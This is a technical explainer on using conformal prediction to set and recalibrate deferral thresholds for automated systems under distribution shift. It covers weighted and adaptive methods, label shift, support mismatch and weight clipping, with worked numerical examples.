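# Recalibrating uncertainty thresholds under distribution shift with weighted and adaptive conformal methods

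## What does a deferral threshold promise, and why does it fail when the data change?

A deferral threshold is a cutoff on a measure of uncertainty. An automated system acts when a case falls on the safe side of the cutoff, for instance by answering a question or taking the next step of a task. Otherwise it defers, passing the case to a person or a safe fallback. Deferral is usually called abstention when the model only answers questions. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule of this kind for classifiers in papers from 1957 and 1970. His rule requires the true probability of each answer, but a trained model supplies only an estimate, which may be very inaccurate.

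Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, sets the threshold using cases with known answers. The operator measures how badly the model did on each case and places the threshold so that a chosen share of them would have come out right. The resulting guarantee is exact for small samples and holds however poor the model is. But it depends on new cases resembling the collected ones, which often stops being true in deployment. Statisticians call this distribution shift. They have three main repairs for it, all built on the same basic construction: reweighting the old cases by how common each kind has become (likelihood-ratio weights), moving the threshold after every observed error (adaptive conformal inference), and recalibrating when a monitor raises an alarm.

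### Computing the threshold

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which divides the data into one part for training the model and a separate part, the calibration set, for setting the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the procedure in a few lines.

It needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction, with higher meaning worse. For a classifier a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer, so an answer with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. The operator computes the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases, sorts the n scores, and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the target error rate, the share of misses the user is willing to accept, and the half-brackets mean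 rounding up. With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case the system then keeps every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set. Coverage means that the correct answer is in the set, miscoverage that it is not, and the theorem is

P(correct answer is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses ranks and assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Because the model was finished before anyone looked at the calibration set, the scores are exchangeable too. If we rank the new case's score (for its correct answer, which nobody knows yet) with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally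 likely to take any of the 100 places. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The formula uses n+1 because the ranking includes the new case.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) points out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, although the prediction sets become too large to be useful. In the extreme case, the method returns every possible answer, so the set always contains the correct one but gives no information about which it is. This happens automatically when there are too few calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest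 score. Because there are only eight scores, the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every answer.

### Two rules for deferring

The simplest way to turn a prediction set into a decision is to act when the set holds exactly one answer and defer otherwise, which we can call the set rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version for robots that plan with a language model. The model generates four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic and a metal bowl stand on the counter, and calibration has set the threshold at 0.8, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both enter the set and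 the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl enters and the robot goes ahead.

If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the task fails only when the set misses the right step, so the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee on task completion. This depends on the assumption about the person, which calibration does not check. Ren and colleagues report that their system needed 10 to 24% less help than the baselines. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole tasks, each scored by its least confident step, because what the robot does at one step affects what it meets at the next, so single steps are no longer exchangeable.

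How often the set rule lets a system act depends on how many sets contain a single answer, and the choice of score affects that number. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a score that trades off average set size against the share of single-answer sets while keeping the same coverage.

The scalar rule does without sets. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a language model produce several answers to a question and count how many of them agree. That count serves as a confidence value, and the model answers only if the value reaches a cutoff λ. The loss is 1 when the model answers and is wrong, and 0 when it is right or abstains. Writing L(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration cases, they choose the smallest cutoff with

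n/(n+1) · L(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this permits at most nine wrong answers among the 99. That is the same margin as before, because the 90th smallest of 99 scores leaves nine above it. The extra 1/(n+1) counts the unseen case as an error.

This method is called conformal risk control, and its proof resembles the rank argument. If we could see all 100 cases, including the new one, we could choose the lowest cutoff that keeps their average loss within α. The actual cutoff is at least as strict, because we calculate it by counting the unseen case as wrong, whatever the truth. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at the hypothetical cutoff equals their average loss. A stricter cutoff cannot raise that expected loss, because abstaining more never adds a wrong answer.

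The set rule and the scalar rule sometimes take the same form. With the one-minus-probability score and a threshold below 0.5, an answer needs a probability above one half to enter the set. At most one answer can meet that condition, so every set has one answer or none, and the set rule reduces to a cutoff on the top probability. The calibration still differs because the set rule counts every miss toward α, including misses in cases where the system defers anyway. The scalar rule counts only wrong actions, so it will usually defer less at the same α.

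### What the target error rate counts

Under either rule, the guarantee bounds the acted-and-wrong rate, which is the share of all cases, including deferred ones, in which the system acted and was wrong. A user who hears "a 10% error rate" will probably think of the share of actions that were wrong, which is the acted-and-wrong rate divided by the share of cases in which the system acts. If a system defers 800 of 1,000 cases and acts wrongly in 100 of the other 200, its acted-and-wrong rate is 10% and the guarantee at α = 0.1 holds, but half of its actions were wrong. A system that always defers satisfies any target, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note, so an acted-and-wrong rate means little without the deferral rate.

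For questions with two possible answers Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out where the misses go. A set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all remaining misses fall on the single-answer sets, the ones the system acts on. When overall miscoverage equals α, simple bookkeeping gives

error among single-answer sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets.

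At α = 0.1, if no sets are empty and 40% contain a single answer, the error rate among actions is 25%. The two-answer sets always contain the correct answer, so they bring the average error rate down to 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers on this use of conformal prediction had misstated the error rate among accepted predictions.

The gap between the acted-and-wrong rate and the error rate among answers matters more when a system acts less often. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied abstention for models that translate plain-language questions into database queries. Calibrated in the usual way at α = 0.1, their systems answered 72 to 98% of questions. At 72%, a 10% acted-and-wrong rate means that about 14% of answers are wrong. The gap becomes dangerous in systems that defer most of the time, which tend to be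 deployed where errors have serious consequences.

A cutoff can be chosen to control the error rate among actions directly. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a list of candidate cutoffs in advance. For each, they count accepted and wrong answers on the calibration set and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. They then pick the most permissive cutoff whose bound stays within α. If no cutoff qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable. This stronger guarantee requires more data. With 20 candidate cutoffs and 95% confidence overall, a cutoff needs at least 57 accepted calibration answers to qualify at α = 0.1, even if none is wrong. The guarantee also requires more deferral. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound by Kotte, which shows that a model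 that is wrong at a rate μ above α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target is 10%, an ideal rule that abstained only on wrong answers would still have to abstain on 22% of inputs.

A deferral threshold can also miss its target because the labels used to calibrate it are wrong. The database-query systems label a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. When Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge the answers blind, systems calibrated to a 10% target had acted-and-wrong rates of 20.0% and 17.2%. The data had not shifted, since the calibration and test questions were random halves of one benchmark. Those rates come from two models and 508 questions, so they should not be assumed to hold elsewhere, but the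 same labeling problem can surely occur in other systems.

### One calibration set is one draw

The probability in the theorem averages over both the new case and the calibration set. An operator typically has only one calibration set, and the true coverage of the threshold it produces is near 90% but may be above or below it. For continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage, a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where n is the number of calibration cases and l is (n+1)α rounded down. Its standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/n), which at α = 0.1 is 3 percentage points for n = 100 and 1 point for n = 1,000. A true error rate of 13% is therefore not unusual for a threshold based on 100 cases, even if every assumption holds. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most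 purposes.

An operator who wants a guarantee for the particular threshold in use can get one by calibrating at a stricter level. Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 scenarios and choose the level so that the true coverage meets the target with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set. For a 10% miscoverage target, this means calibrating at roughly 7%.

A suspected shift has to be judged against the size of these fluctuations. If a system calibrated on 100 cases shows 13% errors, the data may have changed, or the calibration cases may, by chance, have been slightly easier than usual.

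### How the data can change

The rank argument holds only if the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. If new cases tend to score higher than the old ones, more than 10% of them will land above the threshold, and the theorem can't be used to calculate how many more. Scores can shift upward for several reasons, which require different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that diagnoses from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used in a hospital where 95% of patients are adults. Under label shift, the correct answers change in frequency while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during an epidemic, but those who have it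 show the usual symptoms.

The relation between input and answer can also change. After a new tax law, the same question about a deduction has a different correct answer. This kind of shift is harder to notice because the inputs may look the same, so detecting it requires outcomes or fresh labels. Covariate shift is the most tractable kind because it can be detected from the inputs alone.

Finally, the model may change even when the users and the world do not. Dong and Shinnou's exchangeability assumption requires the deployed model and its sampling procedure to stay fixed. A provider's update breaks that condition, and the old scores then describe a model that is no longer running.

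When exchangeability fails, a threshold loses its guarantee, and its performance may or may not get worse. Liu and colleagues also calibrated on questions about 9 databases and tested on questions about 10 others, a setup for which they claim no guarantee. Judged by the labels used for calibration, the four models' average acted-and-wrong rates were still between 8.9 and 11.0%. These are averages over 200 random divisions of the databases, so the rate for a single division could be quite different.

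### Easy and hard cases

When performance does change with the data, it is usually because the 90% was an average over cases of unequal difficulty. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extreme example in which the prediction sets always cover the true answer for a group that makes up 90% of the population and never cover it for the remaining 10%, yet overall coverage is a valid 90%.

A milder version will serve as a running example. Say that a threshold calibrated at α = 0.1 misses the correct answer in 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. While easy cases make up 90% of the traffic, the miss rate is

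0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%,

exactly on target. Now the system goes to a new group of users, and half of the cases are hard:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 2.5% + 27.5% = 30%.

The threshold and the model are the same, and the model performs as well on any given case as it did before. Only the mix of easy and hard cases has changed, so this is a pure covariate shift, provided that difficulty can be identified from the inputs. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of hard cases raises the miss rate by five percentage points. If all the traffic were easy, the miss rate would fall to 5%, and the system would defer more than it needs to.

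How much of the 30% miss rate turns into wrong actions depends on the deferral rule. Under the set rule, a hard case may well produce a set of several answers that omits the right one, but the system then defers, so the miss does no direct harm. The rate at which the system acts and is wrong is therefore at most 30%, and it reaches that ceiling only if every miss occurs in a single-answer set. A model that is confidently wrong on hard cases will come close to that ceiling.

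If the operator knows in advance which cases are hard, they can calibrate easy and hard cases separately, each with its own threshold, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. The miss rate is then at most 10% in each group, whatever the mix. But there may be too few hard cases to calibrate on. Among 100 calibration cases of the original kind, only about ten are hard. With ten, the formula picks the highest score, which makes the threshold very noisy, and with eight it returns the full set. A stronger guarantee, 90% coverage for every individual input, is impossible in general without more assumptions.

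The old calibration set still contains hard cases, but in the wrong proportion for the new users. If the operator can estimate how the proportions have changed, likelihood-ratio weights can correct the mismatch.

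## How can old calibration data be reweighted to fit new inputs?

The likelihood-ratio weight w(x) is the frequency of input x in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration data. In the running example, where the share of hard cases rose from 10% to 50%, an easy case has weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a hard case has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. For continuous inputs, w(x) is a ratio of probability densities. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build these weights into the conformal threshold and proved that doing so restores the average coverage guarantee under covariate shift.

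### The weighted threshold

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration cases, and the unseen new case, an equal share of 1/(n+1). The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new case gets the share w(x) divided by the same sum. Nobody knows its score yet, so the method puts this share at infinity, as if the new case had scored worse than all the others. The threshold is the weighted quantile, the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. With equal weights this is the old threshold again. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so it is enough to know the weights up to a constant.

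Suppose 90 of 100 calibration cases are easy and 10 are hard. Weighting each easy case by 0.56 and each hard case by 5 gives both groups a total weight of 50. The old threshold misses about 4.5 of the easy cases and 5.5 of the hard ones. These misses have a combined weight of 30 out of 100, which matches the 30% miss rate in deployment.

The threshold has to rise to get back to 10%. If the new input is hard, the total weight is 105, and at most 10.5 of it may lie above the threshold. The new case takes up 5 of that, leaving 5.5, which is enough for either one hard calibration case or nine easy ones. If the new input is easy, 9.5 remains, enough for one hard case and eight easy ones. The threshold therefore depends on the input and is more conservative for hard cases. When the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the system returns the full set.

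The same shares work for the scalar rule. The operator replaces the average loss with a weighted average, counts the unseen case as an error weighted by its own share, and chooses the smallest cutoff that keeps the total within α.

### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof uses the rank argument, but with unequal chances of each case being the new one. Suppose we receive all n+1 cases with their correct answers, but in shuffled order, so we can't tell which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new case under exchangeability, but under covariate shift a hard case is more likely to be new than an easy one, because hard cases used to be rare and are now common.

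If case i is the new one, the joint density of all n+1 cases is the product of the old densities of the other cases and the new density of case i. Covariate shift changes only how common each input is, so the new density of case i is its old density times w(x_i). The joint density is therefore the product of all n+1 old densities, times w(x_i). The product of old densities is the same whichever case is new, so the chance that case i is the new one is proportional to w(x_i). Dividing w(x_i) by the sum of the weights gives the exact chance, which is the share defined above. Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this structure weighted exchangeable.

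The new score is then a draw from the n+1 scores with these chances, so it is at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. That quantile depends on the new case's unknown score, but replacing that score with infinity doesn't change whether the case is covered, because raising a score that is already above the quantile leaves the quantile the same.

As before, the guarantee averages over both the calibration set and the new case. Without ties, ordinary coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1). This bound doesn't hold for the weighted version, because a single heavily weighted case can move the weighted quantile by a large step. In the example, each hard case is a step of nearly five percentage points. The system may then exceed its target coverage and defer more often than it needs to.

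### What reweighting costs

Reweighting makes the threshold depend heavily on a few cases, which makes it noisier. A common rule of thumb for how noisy is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

with both sums over the calibration cases. In the example it is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²) = 10,000 / 278 = 36. The 100 cases are worth about as much as 36 cases from the new population. By the formula for unweighted calibration, the standard deviation of the true coverage rises from 3 percentage points to 5.

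Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter, about 375 cases. From the remaining half they drew a shifted test set, in which some values of two of the five input variables were more common. They repeated this over 5,000 random splits with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% on average. Under the shift it covered only 82.2%, and the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage did without the shift. The ordinary method had almost the same spread on unshifted data when it used only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size.

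The rule of thumb ignores which cases the system misses. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a preprint from September, works out how far the true miss rate of one particular threshold can stray from the target. For a large calibration set of n cases, its variance is approximately

[α²K² + (1 − 2α) · M] / n.

K² is the average weight over the deployment population. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights over the old population. M is the same average as K², but with the weight of every covered case set to zero. If misses are unrelated to the weights, the formula gives the same answer as the effective sample size. In the worst case, the misses are the fraction α of the deployment population with the largest weights, and M is α times the average weight in that fraction.

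In the running example, K² is 2.78, and M is 0.5 if all the misses are hard cases. The standard deviation is then about 6.5 points, and the 100 calibration cases are equivalent to only about 21. These figures are more realistic here because most of the misses are hard cases.

Earlier bounds depend on the largest weight, which can make them far too pessimistic. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the deployment population. Inputs in this subgroup have a weight of about 21, and all others have a weight of about 0.99. A bound based on the largest weight effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. But the chi-squared divergence is only 0.2, and at a target error rate of 5%, the average weight among the 5% of the population with the highest weights is 5.2. The resulting worst-case variance is about a quarter of the value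 based on the largest weight. The largest weight still appears in Pournaderi's bounds, but in terms that shrink as the calibration set grows.

Part of this deviation is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any covariate shift and any way of choosing a single threshold, there are score distributions for which the miss rate differs from the target by order √(K²α(1−α)/n). It is an open question whether another method could avoid the extra deviation that arises when misses fall on heavily weighted inputs.

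An operator who wants a guarantee for the threshold in use can again calibrate at a stricter level, and Pournaderi gives an explicit formula for the margin. For the half-and-half deployment, with α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, fewer than about 330 calibration cases yield only the full set. With 1,000 cases the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so the operator has to calibrate at 4.6% to certify 10%. The formula is conservative because it allows for the worst case. In Pournaderi's simulations, thresholds with a margin almost never missed their target, while those without one missed it for roughly half of the calibration sets.

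For small shifts, ignoring the weights may be better. The rare subgroup can add at most about one percentage point to the miss rate, so calibrating the unweighted scores to a 4% miss rate is enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5%. With 2,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, this gave intervals 12% wider than the weighted method without a margin, while Pournaderi's best weighted threshold without a cap on the weights gave intervals 19% wider. With 20,000 cases, the extra width was 7% for the unweighted method and 5% for Pournaderi's.

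### Estimating the weights

In practice the operator has to estimate w(x). The usual method needs a sample of new inputs but no correct answers for them. The operator labels the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1 and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p). These odds are proportional to the likelihood ratio, and the constant cancels. With 100 old inputs and 100 new ones from the running example, 50 of the 140 easy inputs are new, so their weight is 50/90 ≈ 0.56. Of the 60 hard inputs, 50 are new, so their weight is 50/10 = 5.

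In the wing-section experiment, weights estimated with either logistic regression or random forests gave 91.0% coverage. The test was favorable because there were only five input variables and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which would mean an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, some of their random-forest intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

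Estimating a ratio of densities is much harder for images or text than for five numbers. The operator can sometimes avoid it, when the whole shift comes from a change in one simple variable. When the MRI system moves from an even mix of adults and infants to a hospital with 95% adults, it needs only two weights, 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for adults and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for infants. These weights are valid if, within each age group, the scans and their relation to the diagnoses are alike in both places. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a hospital could then share just the proportion of patients in each group and keep the sensitive variable private.

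Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès that the average loss is at most half the mean absolute error of the weights over the old population. Suppose the operator in the running example believes that 30% of the new cases are hard, when the true share is 50%. The estimated weights for easy and hard cases are then 0.78 and 3 instead of 0.56 and 5. The bound on the loss is 20 percentage points, but the real loss is smaller. With a large calibration set, a threshold that meets the 10% target under the assumed mix can miss at most a third of the hard cases, since 30% × 1/3 is already 10%. The miss rate under the true mix is therefore at most 16.7%.

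The bound is loose because errors in the weights affect coverage only to the extent that they are related to the scores. If the operator misjudges how common two kinds of input are, but the model does equally well on both, coverage stays the same. Pournaderi formalizes this and tests it in a simulation with five input variables. With weights from logistic regression, the general bound allowed a loss of 2 to 6 points, but the discrepancy that affects coverage was only 0.2 to 0.5 points. A cruder density estimate had much larger weight errors, yet its discrepancy was only 0.3 points. It still could not be used to certify a particular threshold, because it put the largest weight at 36 when the true value was about 4, which raised the required margin above α.

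The operator can't measure this discrepancy from the old labeled cases and the estimated weights. The weights also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers, or in the model that produces the scores.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the answer instead of the input. If 10% of the calibration patients had flu and an epidemic has raised the share to 30%, a calibration case with flu gets weight 0.3/0.1 = 3, and one without it gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the system computes a separate threshold for each candidate answer, giving the new case weight 3 when it tests "flu" and 0.78 when it tests "no flu". Each answer enters the prediction set if its score is within its threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this restores the coverage guarantee.

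The same theorem covers any shift for which the operator knows the likelihood ratio of complete cases, meaning inputs paired with their answers. Estimating this ratio would normally take many new labeled cases, and an operator who had them could recalibrate on them instead. Covariate shift and label shift are easier to handle because the ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the answer under label shift. For label shift, the operator needs the new frequencies of the answers, which might come from public health figures.

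### Favoring recent data when the shift is unknown

Often the data drift and nobody can say how. An operator might then simply trust recent cases more than old ones. Barber and colleagues published a bound in 2023 on what this can cost, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of it in their textbook. The weights w_1, …, w_n for the old cases and w_{n+1} for the new one must add up to 1, the new case must have at least as much weight as any other, and the operator has to fix them without looking at the data. Then

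coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i · d_i,

where the sum runs over the n old cases. Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when old case i and the new case trade places. The measure is total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

In the proof, the new case trades places with old case i with probability w_i, or stays where it is with probability w_{n+1}. A trade with case i changes the probability of coverage by at most d_i, which accounts for the sum. After the trade, the case in the last position is case i with probability w_i, so the weighted quantile covers it with probability at least 1 − α, as in the earlier proof. The condition on the new case's weight ensures that the threshold computed after the trade is still high enough.

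For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero and the weights do not harm average coverage. For drifting data, suppose d_i grows by 0.0002 with each step back in time. With equal weights on the last 1,000 cases, the average distance is about 0.1, and the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the average distance falls to about 0.02 and the possible loss to 2 points. But the effective sample size is only about 200, however long the history, so the threshold fluctuates more.

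Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, these weights require no model of the shift, and the bound also holds when the relation between inputs and answers changes. However, the bound only limits the loss, and it can be loose. In the running example, with equal weights, every d_i is 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of about 40 points, while the actual loss is 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the proof needs only the distances between scores, which are often smaller than those between complete cases. But an operator rarely knows either set of distances, so the bound is more useful as a reason to favor recent data than as a guarantee.

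### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Sometimes the operator knows which groups of cases exist but not how common each will be. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier that estimates which group each new input belongs to. If it gives group k the probability λ_k, the threshold is the smallest score q that satisfies

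Σ λ_k · m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of calibration cases in group k and m_k(q) is how many of them score at or below q. When the classifier is certain of the group, this amounts to calibrating each group separately. When it is unsure, the groups share the threshold in proportion to their probabilities. A second version averages the classifier's probabilities over a whole batch of new inputs and uses one threshold for all of them.

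Wang and colleagues prove the coverage guarantee for a perfect classifier, which always gives the true probabilities, and for a multicalibrated one. A classifier is multicalibrated here if, in every possible deployment mix, its predicted probabilities match the actual shares of the groups among inputs that receive the same prediction. The batch version needs only a multiaccurate classifier, whose predictions are right on average in each mix. Even this is demanding when groups overlap, although Wang and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy. An ambiguous input is more likely to be a hard case in a mix with many hard cases, so no fixed classifier can give the right probability in every mix unless the inputs more or less reveal their group.

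Wang and colleagues used 26 groups of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The groups are broad categories of objects, so the images reveal which group they belong to fairly well. In 100 simulated deployments, most dominated by a few groups, both versions maintained the target coverage of 95% every time, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short in some. Calibrating for the hardest group also maintained the coverage, but was far more cautious than necessary.

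A third method needs no group labels. For each new input, it keeps only the most similar calibration cases (the top 10% in the image experiments) and weights them by similarity. It met the target in most of the simulated deployments but has no proven guarantee. The weights are similarities rather than likelihood ratios, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that plain similarity weights lose the coverage guarantee even when the data have not shifted. An additional calibration step can restore the guarantee for exchangeable data.

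Wang and colleagues also used the similarity method to flag false language-model answers. They had LLaMA-3-8B answer trivia questions and school mathematics problems, mixed in varying proportions, and set the threshold to catch a chosen share of the false answers. Both the ordinary and the weighted threshold came close to that share on average, but the weighted one's results varied less across mixtures. Trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart by their wording, so the method may do less well where hard questions look much like easy ones.

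## What should the system do with inputs unlike anything in the calibration data?

When an input has too few counterparts in the calibration data, its own share of the total weight can exceed α. Weighted conformal prediction then returns the full set and the system defers. If the share is 20%, the calibration scores hold only the other 80% of the weight and can never reach the required 90%, whatever they are. A finite threshold exists exactly when

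w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) ≤ α.

With eight equally weighted calibration cases, the new case has a weight of 1/9, or about 11%. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the prediction set is the full set.

### Two hard cases in a hundred

Suppose the calibration set contains 98 easy cases and 2 hard ones, and half of the deployment inputs are hard. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51 and each hard case gets 0.5/0.02 = 25, so each group has a total weight of 50. A new hard input raises the total to 125 and accounts for 25/125 = 20% of it. Because this exceeds α = 0.1, its prediction set is full and the system defers. A new easy input accounts for only about 0.5% of the total, so it gets a finite threshold. That threshold must be at least as high as both hard calibration scores, because each hard case has about 25% of the weight and at most 10% can lie above the threshold.

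Collecting more easy cases doesn't help. With 980 easy cases and 2 hard ones, each hard case has a weight of 245.5, and a new hard input still has 20% of the total weight. A new hard input's share is π/(h + π), where h is the number of hard calibration cases and π is the fraction of deployment inputs that are hard. With π = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a finite threshold requires at least five hard calibration cases.

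The system should defer here. Suppose hard cases always score higher than easy ones. The highest threshold available from the calibration scores is then the higher of the two hard scores. A third hard case is equally likely to take any of the three ranks, so it exceeds both with probability 1/3. Since half of the inputs are hard, this threshold would miss about 17% of all inputs, even if it never missed an easy one.

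The condition for a full set involves only the weights, so when it is met, the system has to defer even if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99. This makes the full set a useful safeguard against confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

### Few similar cases or none at all

In the example, similar cases exist, but the calibration set has too few of them. More data from the same source would eventually fix this. The theorem also covers samples that happen to contain no hard cases. If 2% of the calibration population is hard, a sample of 100 has no hard cases about 13% of the time. A hard input's true weight is then still 25, but its share of the total weight rises to about 33%, so the system defers.

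The likelihood ratio is undefined when the calibration population contains nothing like the new input. Suppose a hospital calibrates the MRI system only on adults and then uses it where a fifth of the patients are infants. The ratio for an infant would be a positive number divided by zero. The coverage theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues rules this out by assuming absolute continuity, which means that any kind of input with zero probability in the calibration population also has zero probability in deployment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption support mismatch. The operator can sensibly treat the weight as infinite and return the full set, but this is an added convention that doesn't follow from the theorem.

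If the system gives infants small sets instead, it may miss the right diagnosis for every one of them. If 80% of patients are adults and coverage for them is 90%, overall coverage could be as low as 0.8 × 90% = 72%. More scans from the same adult clinic wouldn't change this.

### How the warning disappears in practice

Many implementations simplify the method by leaving out the new input's own weight and using one threshold for all inputs, which removes the full set. Pournaderi considers this the natural choice in practice, and shows that dropping the weight can only lower the threshold. The calibration shares then add up to 1, so the threshold is always finite. In the example with two hard cases, the system would no longer defer automatically on hard inputs and could miss up to a third of them.

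Even if the operator keeps the new input's weight, it is only an estimate. In the wing-section experiment, the random forests gave infinite weights in about 2% of cases. Those weights may have been the most informative, since they marked inputs that the classifier could fully distinguish from the calibration data. But the cap of 0.99 on the probability limits every weight to 99. If there are 1,000 calibration cases with an average weight of 1, an input with weight 99 holds 99/1,099, or about 9%, of the total. At α = 0.1, that is too little for the system to return the full set, however strange the input. With the same α and average weight, capping weights at B has this effect once the calibration set has at least 9B cases.

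The estimated weights are also least reliable where they matter most. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that a tiny error in a probability near 1 can change the weight enormously. If the true probability of being new is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.9999, the estimated weight is 9,999 instead of 99. The reverse error makes the weight about a hundred times too small and may remove the warning. When an input resembles neither the old sample nor the new one, the classifier is extrapolating and may confidently label it old, which gives the input a small weight and possibly a small prediction set.

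### Paying for clipped weights

Capping the weights, or clipping them, is not always a mistake, because extreme weights make the threshold very noisy. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show how to correct for it. They build the cap B into the estimation of the weights instead of applying it afterwards, which makes the estimates more stable. They then measure the weight lost to clipping,

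Δ_B = 1 − (average of the clipped weights over the old population),

and raise the coverage target by about that much.

For Pournaderi's rare subgroup, with 0.05% of the calibration population and a weight of about 21, a cap of 5 loses 0.0005 × 16 = 0.008, so the operator raises a 95% target to 95.8%. In the example with 2% hard cases of weight 25, a cap of 10 loses 0.02 × 15 = 0.3. The target would have to rise from 90% to 120%, which is above 100%, so the system can only return the full set. This correction restores the warning that clipping had removed, but the threshold is shared, so every input gets the full set, including the easy ones.

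The average weight can also help detect support mismatch. If a fifth of the deployment inputs have no counterpart in the calibration population, even the true, unclipped weights average only 0.8 over the calibration inputs. The usual method obscures this gap because it divides the weights by their sum. The average is at best a rough check, because Wang and Goel's proofs assume no such mismatch and poor weight estimates could hide a gap or suggest one that doesn't exist.

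The corrected guarantee still holds only on average, so a threshold can meet it while missing every member of Pournaderi's rare subgroup. If a system's rare inputs are the dangerous ones, deferring on them is safer than accepting errors on them as part of the allowed error rate.

### Restricting the guarantee to familiar inputs

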